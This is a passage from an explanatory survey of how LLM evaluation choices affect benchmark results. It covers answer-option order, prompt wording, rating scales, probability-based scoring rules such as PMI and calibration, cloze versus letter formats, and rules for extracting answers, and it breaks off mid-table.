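The order of the options in a multiple-choice test is arbitrary, and so are the symbols in front of them. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, varied both on MMLU, using eleven open models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Phi families. They compared the models' ranking before and after each change. Their measure of agreement is the share of model pairs that stay in the same order, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0.5 for a random reordering. All the results in this table are zero-shot:

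| Change | Share of pairs in the same order |
|---|---|
| Correct answer always at D | 0.86 |
| Rare characters instead of A to D | 0.73 |
| $, &, # and @ instead of A to D | 0.69 |
| Options shuffled (three subjects only) | 0.56 |
| Correct answer always at B, or always at C | 0.53 |
| Correct answer always at A | 0.46 |

Some models moved up or down as many as eight places. Yi-6b, for example, dropped from third to seventh or eighth when the testers used rare characters or the cloze formulation. Mistral-7b and Llama2-7b never moved more than two places. Alzahrani and colleagues suspect that Yi-6b may have adapted to the usual form of the test during training, but they couldn't check this because its training data are not public.

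Putting every correct answer in the same position reveals which letters a model tends to choose. Llama2-7b scored 41.8 on the ordinary MMLU test, 66.4 when the answer was always A and 23.4 when it was always D. Its bias toward A earns it points on questions it can't answer when A is correct. The effect was smaller for stronger models but still large. Yi-34b scored between 66.2 and 78.1, depending on the position of the correct answer. No real test puts all its answers under one letter, so these scores show the size of the bias, not the error in a normal MMLU score.

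Shuffling the options is a more realistic change, but the evidence on it is weaker. Some MMLU options refer to others by letter, so the testers used only three subjects in which they had checked and corrected such questions by hand. With only 300 questions, each score had a margin of error of about 5 points. Seven of the eleven models had started within 7 points of each other, so many of them could have changed rank by chance. The larger shifts, a loss of 8.3 points for Yi-6b and a gain of 6.0 for Llama2-13b-chat, are less likely to be due to chance.

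The scoring rule also affected the ranking. Scoring the letters gave the highest accuracy but also the strongest bias toward certain answer positions. The cloze formulation nearly eliminated this bias, because the prompt doesn't list the options, but it lowered accuracy. As a compromise, Alzahrani and colleagues recommend listing the options in the prompt and scoring the text of each one, normalised for length. They add that this doesn't make the ranking fully stable. The models they tested are now several generations old, so the sizes of these effects may be different for current models.

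### Rewording the instruction or the question

Small changes to the instruction changed the MMLU ranking much less. When Alzahrani and colleagues removed the subject's name from the instruction or ended the prompt with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", more than 90 per cent of model pairs kept their order.

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and ARC-Challenge. They then ran 34 models zero-shot on the original and reworded questions, leaving the answer options and their order unchanged. Most of the models were instruction-tuned open models, from under 1 billion to over 100 billion parameters.

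On average, a model gave the same answer to all six wordings of a question in 70 to 85 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark. Most models also scored lower on the paraphrases. On MMLU, 28 models scored higher with the original wording than with typical mixtures of paraphrases, five showed no clear difference and one scored higher with the paraphrases.

These counts show little about the size of the drop. Lunardi and colleagues drew 1,000 random mixtures of wordings and called a model worse if its original score lay above the middle half of the results. With thousands of questions per benchmark, the middle half is narrow, so even a small loss can count as worse. Average accuracy across all the models was 0.54 on both the first and last paraphrases. The average for the original wording works out at 0.59, which suggests a loss of about 5 percentage points, though the averages may not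 cover exactly the same questions.

The rankings hardly changed. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, was above 0.9 on every benchmark, which means that at least 95 per cent of model pairs kept their order. However, the models' average scores ranged from 0.24, about the level of guessing, to 0.87, and rewording would have to change scores a great deal to reorder models so far apart. The result is weaker evidence that two models a point or two apart would keep their order.

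Consistency by itself is also a poor sign of quality. Some of the weakest models gave the same answer to nearly every question, so rewording the prompt could hardly change their answers. More accurate models tended to be more consistent among those with at least 16 billion parameters (a correlation of 0.79), but less consistent among smaller ones (−0.51).

The drop in accuracy may have causes other than sensitivity to wording. The models may have seen the original questions during training, in which case the original scores were too high. Some paraphrases may also have changed the task. GPT-4o mini was told to avoid negations, which is awkward for an exam question that asks which option is not true. It was also told to complete sentence fragments naturally, but the items in HellaSwag, one of the six benchmarks, are unfinished passages whose correct ending the tested model has to pick. Completing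 the passage could make a different ending fit best. Lunardi and colleagues looked for signs of such problems in the pattern of answers, but had not yet had people check the paraphrases.

### Polite, random and insulting words

Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, left the question as it was and added a single word at the end. The word could be polite ("please"), random ("banana") or more or less insulting. They tested seven models zero-shot on 900 questions with very short answers, 300 each from MMLU, GSM8K and ARC-Easy, a set of simpler science questions. The models could write only one token. Accuracy for four of them, in per cent:

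| Model | No added word | Polite | Random | Highly toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 64.7 | 63.3 | 60.3 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1 | 59.9 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.7 | 24.6 | 25.1 | 26.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.4 | 19.9 | 15.7 | 15.6 |

Tone alone can't explain the drops in accuracy. In six of the seven models, a random word lowered accuracy more than a mild insult such as "silly" did. Stronger insults tended to lower accuracy further, but the random word "banana" lowered GPT-5-nano's accuracy more than the worst obscenities did. Refusals to answer were rare, at under 2.2 per cent.

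Most of Gemini 2.5 Flash's loss came from GSM8K, where a random word lowered its accuracy from 82.0 to 53.0. On ARC-Easy, its accuracy fell only from 36.2 to 34.0. The one-token limit on answers seems largely responsible for the loss. When Shimgekar and colleagues let the models answer freely, a random word lowered Gemini's overall accuracy from 79.4 to 77.7 and GPT-5-nano's from 76.2 to 74.6, and only Gemini's loss was statistically significant. These small losses are consistent with Epoch AI's experiment with gpt-oss, in which the prompt had no significant effect.

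Even when it could answer freely, Qwen 2.5 7B lost 3.9 points with a random word in the prompt, falling from 38.2 to 34.3. But for the two commercial models, a test that restricts the output to one token would show a much larger prompt effect than users would normally see.

### When better wording looks like a better method

Wording differences can also distort comparisons between methods, because the inventors of each method usually write their own prompt. *An Investigation of Prompt Variations for Zero-shot LLM-based Rankers* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem in document search, where a language model reorders the results of a simpler search engine. The model can judge one document at a time (pointwise), choose the better of two (pairwise), pick the best from a small set (setwise) or sort a whole list (listwise). The pointwise method is a form of text classification,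 since the model labels each document as relevant or not.

The published prompts for these methods differed in wording as well as method. The prompt for RankGPT, a listwise system, opens with a statement that the model is "an intelligent assistant that can rank passages". The prompt for a rival system is only a question about whether the passage answers the query. If RankGPT gets better results, the cause could be either sorting whole lists or the opening line.

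To separate the two, Sun and colleagues broke the prompts into parts and recombined them. For the pointwise method, they used four wordings of the task, four output formats, six choices of tone (including "please", a threat of punishment and nothing), the opening role description or none, and four orders of the parts. That makes 4 × 4 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 768 prompts. The other methods had between 48 and 288. They ran all the prompts zero-shot on Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and three sizes of Flan-T5, an older instruction-tuned model from Google.

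In almost every case, some recombined prompt did significantly better than the published one. For the smallest Flan-T5, a published listwise prompt was the worst of all the listwise variants on two of the three test collections. The choice of method still mattered, but the wording sometimes mattered more, and accounting for the variants made the differences between methods less clear. No tone was consistently best, and prompts with "please" or a threat were about as likely to do well as prompts with neither.

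The best of several hundred prompts will beat a single published prompt partly by luck, especially on collections with only 43 to 50 queries each. Comparing each method's best prompt would also favour methods with more variants, giving the pointwise method, with 768, an advantage over the pairwise method, with 48. The original comparisons have a separate problem. The published prompts differed in both method and wording, so their results could not show which was responsible for the differences in score.

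### Label words and rating scales

Renaming the classes can affect current models too, as Cook and Song found when they replaced label names with letters. Labels can also be numbers, as when a researcher asks a model to rate a text instead of classifying it.

*Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, October 2026) tested 16 rating scales on five recent models: GPT 5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8 27B and GLM 5.3 Flash. The models rated the sentiment of 5,000 film reviews, the toxicity of 5,000 online comments and the political leaning of 1,700 sentences from US news. The scales varied in the number of points (3, 5, 11 or 21), whether they allowed decimals and whether they included negative numbers. None of the prompts contained solved examples.

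To compare ratings from different scales, the testers converted each one to a number between 0 and 1:

normalised rating = (rating − lowest point) / (highest point − lowest point)

They then divided this range into three equal categories, which for toxicity were not toxic, moderately toxic and extremely toxic. Changing one feature of the scale moved the normalised rating by about 0.1 on average and put about 20 per cent of the texts in a different category. That share was 8 to 10 per cent for sentiment, 13 to 15 per cent for political leaning and 29 to 40 per cent for toxicity.

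On scales that allowed decimals, the models put 47 to 52 per cent of comments in the highest toxicity category if the scale had negative numbers, and 12 to 22 per cent if it did not. This is probably because toxicity has no opposite. The prompts told the models to give harmless texts the lowest score, but the models seem to have treated 0 as harmless anyway. On a scale from 0 to 10, a rating of 0 is normalised to 0, or not toxic. On a scale from −5 to +5, it becomes (0 + 5) / 10 = 0.5, or moderately toxic, and a rating of 2 already counts as extremely toxic.

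Some of the other movement in ratings comes from rounding. A three-point scale of whole numbers allows only the normalised ratings 0, 0.5 and 1, so a text rated 0.3 on a finer scale has to change. Switching between whole numbers and decimals shifted ratings by 0.146 on three-point scales and by 0.078 on 21-point scales. But the share of texts that changed category stayed between 18 and 20 per cent at every scale length, so rounding can't explain all of the movement. Variation between runs may account for some of the changes, since the three open models ran at temperature 1.0.

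Jo and colleagues also tried prompts with a rubric, a list of criteria for the model to score before its final rating, and found almost the same sensitivity. Letting the open models reason for longer helped only slightly. At the highest reasoning setting, the share of texts that changed category fell by 2.6 percentage points for the switch to or from negative numbers and by 1.1 percentage points for the switch between decimals and whole numbers. It did not fall for changes in the number of points on the scale.

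The choice of scale also affects how well a model appears to do against human labels. For political leaning, the testers compared the three categories with the leaning of the news outlet that published each sentence. This is a crude standard, because a left-leaning outlet also prints neutral sentences. With the same model and type of prompt, macro-F1 differed by 0.09 to 0.23 between the best and worst of the 16 scales. On whole-number scales, it averaged 0.58 with three points and 0.48 with 21, so two teams could report scores 0.10 apart just because one used a finer scale.

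## How does scoring by probability favour some labels over others?

The same model can get different scores on the same prompt and test items, depending on which rule testers use to compare label probabilities. The simplest rule picks the most probable label, which favours short labels and common words. Testers have devised corrections for both biases, but a correction can go too far and favour other labels.

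### Four rules for comparing labels

Testers usually work with log-probabilities, because the logarithm turns the product of a label's token probabilities into a sum. The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so the most likely label has the log-probability closest to zero. With natural logarithms, −2.0 stands for a probability of 0.135 and −4.5 for 0.011.

Suppose a model has to file a news item under "Sports" or "Science and technology" (the figures here are invented). "Sports" has one token and 6 characters. Its log-probability is −2.0 after the item and −6.0 after a prompt that contains only "Topic:". "Science and technology" has three tokens and 22 characters. Its log-probability is −4.5 after the item and −7.0 after the "Topic:" prompt.

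| Rule | Calculation | "Sports" | "Science and technology" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | log-probability | −2.0 | −4.5 | Sports |
| Per token | log-probability / tokens | −2.0 | −1.5 | Science and technology |
| Per character | log-probability / characters | −0.33 | −0.20 | Science and technology |
| Pointwise mutual information (PMI) | log-probability − log-probability without the item | 4.0 | 2.5 | Sports |

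The raw rule doesn't correct for length, so the longer label, "Science and technology", is at a disadvantage even when the item is about a telescope. A rare word also gets a lower probability than a common one with the same meaning.

Dividing by the number of tokens removes the penalty for length, but it favours labels whose later tokens are easy to predict. The −4.5 in the example might be the sum of −4.2 for "Science", −0.2 for "and" and −0.1 for "technology". The model then gives "Science" a much lower probability than "Sports" as the first token, but the two nearly certain tokens after it raise the average to −1.5, even though they carry almost no information about the news item.

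The per-character rule has a similar effect, but its divisor doesn't depend on how a model splits text into tokens. Testers disagree about whether that dependence matters. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual training dataset, normalises by tokens because all the models it compares split text the same way. Gu and colleagues consider the dependence irrelevant because the rule only ranks one model's options for one question. Even so, dividing by tokens corrects the same label differently for two models that split it differently.

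Dividing a label's log-probability by its number of characters can also favour a label just because it is longer. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, both answers are single tokens, but "yes" has three characters and "no" has two. If a model gives "no" a log-probability of −0.65 and "yes" −0.75, "no" is more likely. After the division, the scores become −0.325 and −0.25, so "yes" is chosen instead. In the 5-shot runs of Gu and colleagues, this effect raised the BoolQ score of Pythia-1B, a small base model, from 56.6 to 61.1.

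PMI measures how much more likely a label becomes when the prompt contains the item. In the example, adding the item makes "Sports" about 55 times as likely (e⁴·⁰) and "Science and technology" about 12 times as likely (e²·⁵). This comparison removes the advantage of common words and most of the penalty for length, since both affect the label with or without the item. But the result also depends on the model's estimate for the label under the bare prompt, which may be poor for text that is rare in its training data. If the bare prompt had given "Science and technology" a log probability of −9.0 instead of −7.0, that label would have scored 4.5 and won. PMI can also give too much weight to an odd answer just because its probability under the bare prompt was tiny.

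The choice between these rules can decide which of two models looks better. Gu and colleagues scored 15 base models under all four rules on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, using prompts that included five solved examples but did not list the answer options. OLMo-7B-0424 beat Falcon-7B by 1.6 points under the raw rule (71.6 to 70.0) but lost by 10.5 points under the per-token rule (59.0 to 69.5).

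### Surface form competition

PMI became a common way of scoring answers after *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) explained why the most probable option is often wrong. A language model spreads a fixed total of probability over every possible text, so different wordings of the same thing, called surface forms, compete for it.

One of their examples is a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". Only the whirlpool bath makes sense, but a model that isn't given the options may put most of its probability on "Bathtub", a good answer that isn't on the list. That leaves little for "Whirlpool bath", and a common word such as "Cup" may score higher. Similarly, GPT-3 chose "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but it gave "Canada" a higher probability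 than "U.S. of A."

To correct for this, Holtzman and colleagues compared each option's probability after the question with its probability after a short phrase typical of the task. For CommonsenseQA, the phrase was "? the answer is:". A phrase of this kind gives a better baseline than an empty prompt, because the model then expects some kind of answer and not just any text. They called the method domain-conditional PMI and tested it zero-shot on 16 test sets, using four sizes each of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Depending on the model's size, it gave the best score, or tied for it, on 62 to 87 per cent of the test sets. The results for the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, show how much the best rule varied from test to test:

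| Test | Raw | Per token | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

PMI did badly where the likelihood of the answer alone is a useful clue. GPT-2 wrote the wrong endings in HellaSwag, and many are on topic but oddly worded, an oddness that PMI cancels out. Many correct answers in ARC-Easy are stock phrases, which favours a rule that rewards familiar text. Gu and colleagues found much the same pattern in newer base models with 5-shot prompts. On average across their 15 models, PMI raised the raw score on OpenBookQA from 33.0 to 54.1, but on HellaSwag it reached only 61.2, compared with 74.5 for the per-character rule.

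Holtzman and colleagues also tried to remove the competition between answer options. They used COPA, a test in which the model picks the likelier cause or effect. One item begins "The bar closed because" and offers "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". They reversed such items, so that the model had to continue both "It was crowded so" and "It was 3 AM so" with "the bar closed". The options then no longer compete, because the tester always measures the probability of the same text. In the original order, GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and the equally good "it was 3:30 AM" about −20, which makes the second wording about 55 times less likely. After the reversal, "the bar closed" had a log-probability of about −12 with either wording.

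On the reversed test, the raw, per-token and PMI rules necessarily gave identical scores, because dividing by the same length or subtracting the same baseline can't change the order of two options. Comparing raw scores with and without the competition is a better test of the theory. Without it, raw scores rose for four of the eight models, stayed level for one and fell for three, including the largest GPT-3, which dropped from 85.2 to 83.6. Holtzman and colleagues conclude that surface form competition is the main reason for low raw scores. Their examples show clearly that it exists, but these results are weaker evidence that it causes most of the loss. The reversed sentences are less natural than the originals, which may have hidden part of the gain.

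This explanation also suggests why dividing by length often helps. If all tokens were about equally common, a text's log-probability without the question would be roughly proportional to its number of tokens. Length would then be a crude substitute for the baseline in PMI, although PMI subtracts the baseline instead of dividing by it.

### Contextual calibration

Topic and sentiment labels stay the same for every item, so a tester can estimate a model's bias towards each label just once. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) did this by replacing the test item with content-free text, such as "N/A". With one positive and one negative solved example in the prompt, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8 per cent probability of being positive, whereas an unbiased model would have given 50 per cent.

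Their method, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by its probability for the empty input:

calibrated score = P(label | prompt with the item) / P(label | prompt with "N/A")

Suppose the same model rates a film review as 55 per cent positive and 45 per cent negative. Dividing these by the probabilities it gives without a review produces calibrated scores of 0.55 / 0.618 = 0.89 for positive and 0.45 / 0.382 = 1.18 for negative. The label changes to negative because the review lowered the probability of positive from 61.8 to 55 per cent.

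Zhao and colleagues traced this bias to three causes. GPT-3 tended to repeat labels that were frequent among the solved examples, labels that came near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its training text. Only the last of these preferences can arise in a zero-shot prompt. On DBpedia, which sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 classes of equal size, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the classes, the zero-shot prediction rate correlated at 0.67 with how often the label's name appears in Google's collection of word frequencies.

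Calibration raised the zero-shot accuracy of the largest GPT-3 on five of six classification datasets and left the sixth unchanged. Accuracy rose from 43.9 to 73.9 on AG News and from 22.0 to 59.7 on DBpedia. It also depended on the choice of empty input. In another zero-shot test on AG News, accuracy was 48.5 without calibration, 57.3 with "abc" as the empty input and 64.5 with "N/A". Averaging over three inputs gave 66.5.

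The 30-point gain on AG News can't be assumed for every uncorrected score. Holtzman and colleagues also tested the largest GPT-3 zero-shot on AG News. They got 75.4 with the raw rule and 74.7 with PMI, which divides by a baseline in almost the same way as calibration. Their uncorrected score was higher than the calibrated score of Zhao and colleagues, most likely because each team wrote its own prompts. If a prompt already leads the model to use the labels evenly, calibration has little to correct.

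### Label length bias

Zhao and colleagues worked mainly with labels of one token. For longer labels, testers usually looked only at the first token, which fails when two labels begin with the same token, as "very positive" and "very negative" do. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense studied what happens when testers compare whole labels of different lengths.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense first had Llama 3.1 8B, a base model, sort questions from Yahoo's question-and-answer site into ten topics without solved examples. Under the raw rule, the model predicted short labels such as "Health" and "Sports" far too often. Under the per-token rule, it predicted "Business & Finance" too often, because "Finance" is almost certain to follow "Business &". They use the term "label length bias" for this uneven treatment of short and long labels.

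Calibration alone made matters worse. Suppose that replacing "N/A" with a real news item triples the probability of every token in every label. A label with one token then becomes 3 times as likely, but a label with three tokens becomes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as likely. The longer label therefore gets a much higher calibrated score, even though nothing in the item favours it.

Their remedy, normalised contextual calibration, corrects for length before it divides. For a label of *n* tokens, it takes the *n*th root of the probability, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

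score = P(label | prompt with the item)^(1/n) / P(label | prompt with an empty input)^(1/n)

Both labels now score 3, so neither has an advantage. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense average the denominator over five empty inputs, including a single space and "Lorem ipsum", to make the estimate more stable.

An experiment with an absurd extra label illustrates the differences between the scoring rules. Llama 3.1 8B had to rate the sentence "This product has completely changed my life for the better!" after three solved examples. The possible labels were five grades from "very positive" to "very negative" and a long passage from the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*. The raw rule selected "positive" over "very positive" because the latter has an extra token. The per-token rule selected the Dickens passage because the model can predict nearly every word of it. Plain calibration also selected the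 passage, with a score of 0.99, while normalised calibration selected "very positive", with a score of 0.81.

The effect was nearly as large on real data. The next table gives zero-shot macro-F1, on a scale of 0 to 100, for Llama 3.1 8B. The average covers eight classification datasets with 4 to 150 classes. The model, the prompts and the test items were the same throughout.

| Method | AG News | DBpedia | Average of eight datasets |
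|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 58.5 | 36.8 | 30.6 |
| Per token | 17.7 | 57.6 | 24.9 |
| Calibration of the whole label | 10.0 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| Model writes a label, software finds the nearest permitted one | 56.2 | 44.7 | 40.4 |
| Normalised calibration | 57.8 | 67.4 | 46.7 |

All five models that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense tested scored 10.0 on AG News under plain calibration. The sample of 500 items was balanced, so a model that gives every item the same label scores exactly 10.0, as in the earlier calculation for the full test set. The models had probably chosen "Science and Technology" every time, because it is the only AG News label with more than one token. The 1.0 on DBpedia fits the same explanation. With 14 equal classes, a single repeated label has an F1 of about 0.13, and dividing this by 14 gives about 0.01. These scores therefore result from a fault in the scoring rule and are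 very weak evidence of how well the models can classify the texts.

The choice of rule also mattered far more than model size. Llama 3.1 70B has almost nine times as many parameters as the 8B version, but its zero-shot average was only 1.4 points higher under the raw rule and 0.9 points higher under normalised calibration. Switching the 8B model from the raw rule to normalised calibration added 16.1 points. The rule also changed the ranking of models from different families. Qwen2.5 7B scored 8.6 points higher than Llama 3.1 8B under the per-token rule but 2.6 points lower under normalised calibration.

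Normalised calibration isn't always the best choice. On AG News it didn't improve on the raw rule, and with five solved examples in the prompt it did clearly worse, scoring 78.0 against 83.8. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense explain that the examples had already shown the model all four labels, so the correction was unnecessary. Their zero-shot prompts never listed the labels. Cook and Song did list them, and found almost no difference between summed log-probabilities and written answers in newer models. The large gaps in the table may therefore be typical only of prompts that don't show the model the labels.

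The method can also undervalue a long label. If "and technology" is nearly certain to follow "Science" with or without the news item, the news item can make only the first token more likely. Taking the cube root then divides this evidence by three on the logarithmic scale. In the invented example, "Science and technology" would score 2.5 / 3 = 0.83 on that scale, compared with 4.0 for "Sports".

The same division can also give very different results with a different baseline. In few-shot runs on CommonsenseQA, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense used a full prompt with an empty input in place of the question as the baseline, and plain calibration lowered the macro-F1 of Llama 3.1 8B from 55.7 to 34.7. Gu and colleagues used just the word "Answer:" as the baseline when they applied PMI to the similar Llama3-8B on the same test, and accuracy fell only from 72.0 to 69.9. Readers may therefore be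 unable to reproduce a score from a report that gives only the name of the rule.

### Letters or full answers

A tester can avoid most of these corrections by listing the options in the prompt and scoring only their letters. Letters need no correction for length, and probability isn't split between different wordings of the same answer. However, this multiple-choice formulation is biased towards certain letters and positions, and it works only if the model has learned to answer by letter.

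Gu and colleagues ran 15 base models in both formulations on ten tests, always with 5-shot prompts. Six of the models show the pattern (accuracy in per cent):

| Model | ARC-Challenge, letters | ARC-Challenge, cloze | HellaSwag, letters | HellaSwag, cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 24.1 | 31.4 | 23.6 | 48.0 |
| Falcon-7B | 27.2 | 49.7 | 27.7 | 79.0 |
| StableLM2-1.6B | 50.6 | 47.3 | 52.4 | 70.3 |
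| Llama2-7B | 52.6 | 54.2 | 41.4 | 78.9 |
| Llama3-8B | 79.3 | 57.1 | 63.8 | 81.8 |
| Llama3-70B | 93.7 | 69.0 | 89.1 | 89.5 |

On ARC-Challenge, the eight weakest models did little better than guessing when they had to choose a letter, but all of them did better with the cloze formulation. The strongest model, Llama3-70B, had an error rate of 6.3 per cent when choosing a letter and 31 per cent with the cloze formulation. From the cloze scores alone, Llama3-70B would seem about 12 points better than Llama3-8B and far from mastering the test.

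The two formulations can also rank models differently. Falcon-7B beats the much smaller StableLM2-1.6B by 2.4 points in the cloze formulation, but StableLM2-1.6B wins by 23.4 points when both answer by letter. Falcon-7B can evidently identify many of the correct answers but can't match them to their letters. Gu and colleagues found that another model, OLMo-7B-0424, acquired this skill during training. Its letter scores on MMLU stayed at chance level until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, then rose above its cloze scores, which levelled off.

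The cloze formulation limits how well a model can score because the model can't compare the options. The model can't interpret "none of the above", and a correct answer in unusual words still loses probability to more common wordings. The formulation suits HellaSwag better, since base models learn to continue passages. Even Llama3-70B scored no higher on HellaSwag when it was shown the options.

Alzahrani and colleagues recommend the hybrid formulation as a compromise. The model sees the options in the prompt, and the tester scores the probability it assigns to the text of each one. Because the model can copy an option from the prompt, the tokens after the first few are nearly certain, so a long option loses little probability from its extra length. Gu and colleagues note that hybrid scores usually fall between those of the other two formulations.

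*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the better formulation depends on the model's size. The study tested 26 models with 2 billion parameters and three with at least 7 billion, in four languages, to find the test setup that best tracks a base model's progress during training. The cloze formulation worked better for the small models, while the multiple-choice formulation became more competitive for the large ones.

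A developer who picks a setup without checking it can get a very different ranking from the one another setup would give. Six Norwegian models differed only in their training text, so a developer could compare them to find the best text for a larger model. Two 5-shot setups ranked the six models largely in reverse order, with a Kendall's tau of −0.6, meaning that 12 of the 15 pairs switched order. The model trained on a web collection called MADLAD-400 came first in one ranking and last in the other. One setup used the cloze formulation and the other used letters, but they also differed in normalisation, metric and how they averaged the tests, so the reversal can't be attributed to the formulation alone.

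Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, held more of the setup constant. Quantization stores a model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory, and testers usually judge the damage by comparing scores before and after. Abbas and colleagues did this for eight instruction-tuned models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. On 2,000 items from HaluEval, where the model has to prefer a correct answer to an invented one, they measured these changes for SmolLM2-1.7B after quantization to 4 bits:

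| Scoring rule | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Cloze, averaged over tokens | +9.8 |
| Cloze, summed | +0.8 |
| Letters, original order | −13.6 |
| Letters, average of two orders | −7.3 |

All the changes except the one of 0.8 points were statistically significant. Two teams testing the same model on the same items could thus reach opposite conclusions, one reporting that quantization made the model much better at spotting invented answers and the other that it made the model much worse. Across the models and tests, the changes measured by cloze and by letters had a correlation of only 0.10. If random noise were the only source of disagreement, the correlation could have been as high as about 0.77. These models are very small, and the weakest may hardly be able to answer by letter, so larger models may show better agreement. But the result shows that a biased scoring rule can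 do harm even when a tester uses the same rule before and after a change.

### Closed models and models that reason

All four rules need the probability of every permitted label, but commercial services that return probabilities typically give them for only the 20 most likely tokens, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out. If "world" isn't among them, its probability is unknown. Calibration makes this more likely, because all the labels may be improbable after an empty input such as "N/A". For a label of several tokens, such as "Science and technology", the tester also needs the probability of "and" after "Science". If the model writes "Sports" instead, the service doesn't return that probability, because it lists only alternatives to the tokens that the model wrote.

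Some benchmarks score open and closed models differently. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a zero-shot test of advanced mathematics with three options per question, compares length-normalised log-probabilities for open models but has closed models write their answers. A gap between an open and a closed model on this test may be partly due to the scoring. *Global PIQA* (2025), a commonsense test in more than 100 languages, instead chooses the scoring method by how the model was trained. It scores base models with the cloze formulation, normalised by the length of each answer in bytes, and has instruction-tuned models write their answers.

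Reasoning models pose a problem that access to probabilities doesn't solve. A tester who looks up the probability of "B" directly after the question learns what the model would answer without reasoning, which is not how people use it. The probability that it eventually answers "B" is a sum over all the reasoning it might write first:

P(B | question) = sum over all reasoning texts of P(reasoning | question) × P(B | question, reasoning)

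The tester cannot sum over every possible reasoning text because there are far too many. The tester can let the model write one text and then look up the probability of "B", but by then the reasoning has often settled the answer. The probability is then close to 0 or 1 and adds little to the answer itself. *Global PIQA* therefore lets instruction-tuned models write up to 2,048 tokens. The tester can estimate the full sum by running the same question many times and counting the answers, but the model must generate a full reasoning text for every run.

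## What goes wrong when the label is read from the model's written answer?

When a model reasons before it answers, a program has to find the label in a text that is often long. Failures to find any label show up in the results, but when the program extracts a label other than the model's final answer, the error looks like any other answer.

### Extraction rules and the answers they misread

Five kinds of rule are common. One requires JSON, a notation that stores data as named fields in curly brackets.

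| Rule | What it accepts | An answer it would misread |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | only the label itself | "World news", counted as no answer |
| Search for a label word | any text containing the label | "This isn't sports news", counted as sports |
| Pattern matching | a letter in a set phrase, such as "the answer is B" | "The answer is B only if the gas is ideal, so I choose D", counted as B |
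| Required JSON | a permitted label in a given field | the right label with a missing bracket, counted as no answer |
| LLM judge | any text that a second model considers equivalent to the correct answer | reasoning that stops before it reaches a choice, counted as correct |

Testers usually find such cases by reading outputs, then extend the rule. *SEPAL* (2026), which presents a method for combining the answers of several models, corrected a rule for yes-or-no questions that had missed answers such as "A: Yes" and rescored every affected stored output for all the methods it compared. It also tests its scoring program on reasoning that mentions "yes" or "no" without choosing either.

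Many programs try several patterns in order, starting with the strictest. The standard set for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, starts by looking for the phrase "answer is". The last pattern, according to *ABCD* (2026), takes the final capital letter from A to J that stands alone. It would therefore read "C fits best, though I am not certain" as choosing option I. In the *ABCD* experiments, the first pattern worked for more than 95 per cent of most models' answers, but for only about 70 to 80 per cent of those from two DeepSeek models, mainly because of formatting faults such as missing spaces.

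A longer list of patterns doesn't remove the problem. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) used twelve patterns, then searched for the full text of an option, and still reported that extraction errors were common.

Some testers therefore use a language model to read the answer. An LLM extractor reports which option the text names, whereas an LLM judge is given the correct answer and decides whether the text matches it. An extractor may try to solve the question itself, so the prompt in *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) forbids this and requires the model to return "NO_ANSWER" if it can't identify a clear choice. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) ran both a set of patterns and GPT-4o mini on each multiple-choice answer, and used the patterns' result only when GPT-4o mini returned none.

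A language model can be worse than a simple text search at identifying which option an answer chose. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) labelled 2,070 answers to opinion-poll questions by hand and tested several extractors on a fifth of them. String matching identified the chosen option in 55 per cent of cases. Mistral 7B identified it in 35 per cent without solved examples, 72 per cent with four, and 96 per cent after fine-tuning on 80 labelled answers.

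Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, compared pattern matching, first-token probabilities and LLM extractors with human readings of multiple-choice answers. The methods' results differed from one another and from the human readings. The traditional methods often underestimated the models' performance, while the LLM extractors made systematic errors. In zero-shot tests on OpenBookQA, the models' ranking depended on the method.

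### Unreadable answers and refusals

When no rule finds a label in the answer, the tester has to decide how to score the item. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 items. Model A gives 900 readable answers, and 810 of them are right. Model B gives 1,000 readable answers, and 850 of them are right.

| Unreadable answers are | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| left out | 810 / 900 = 90.0% | 85.0% | A, by 5.0 points |
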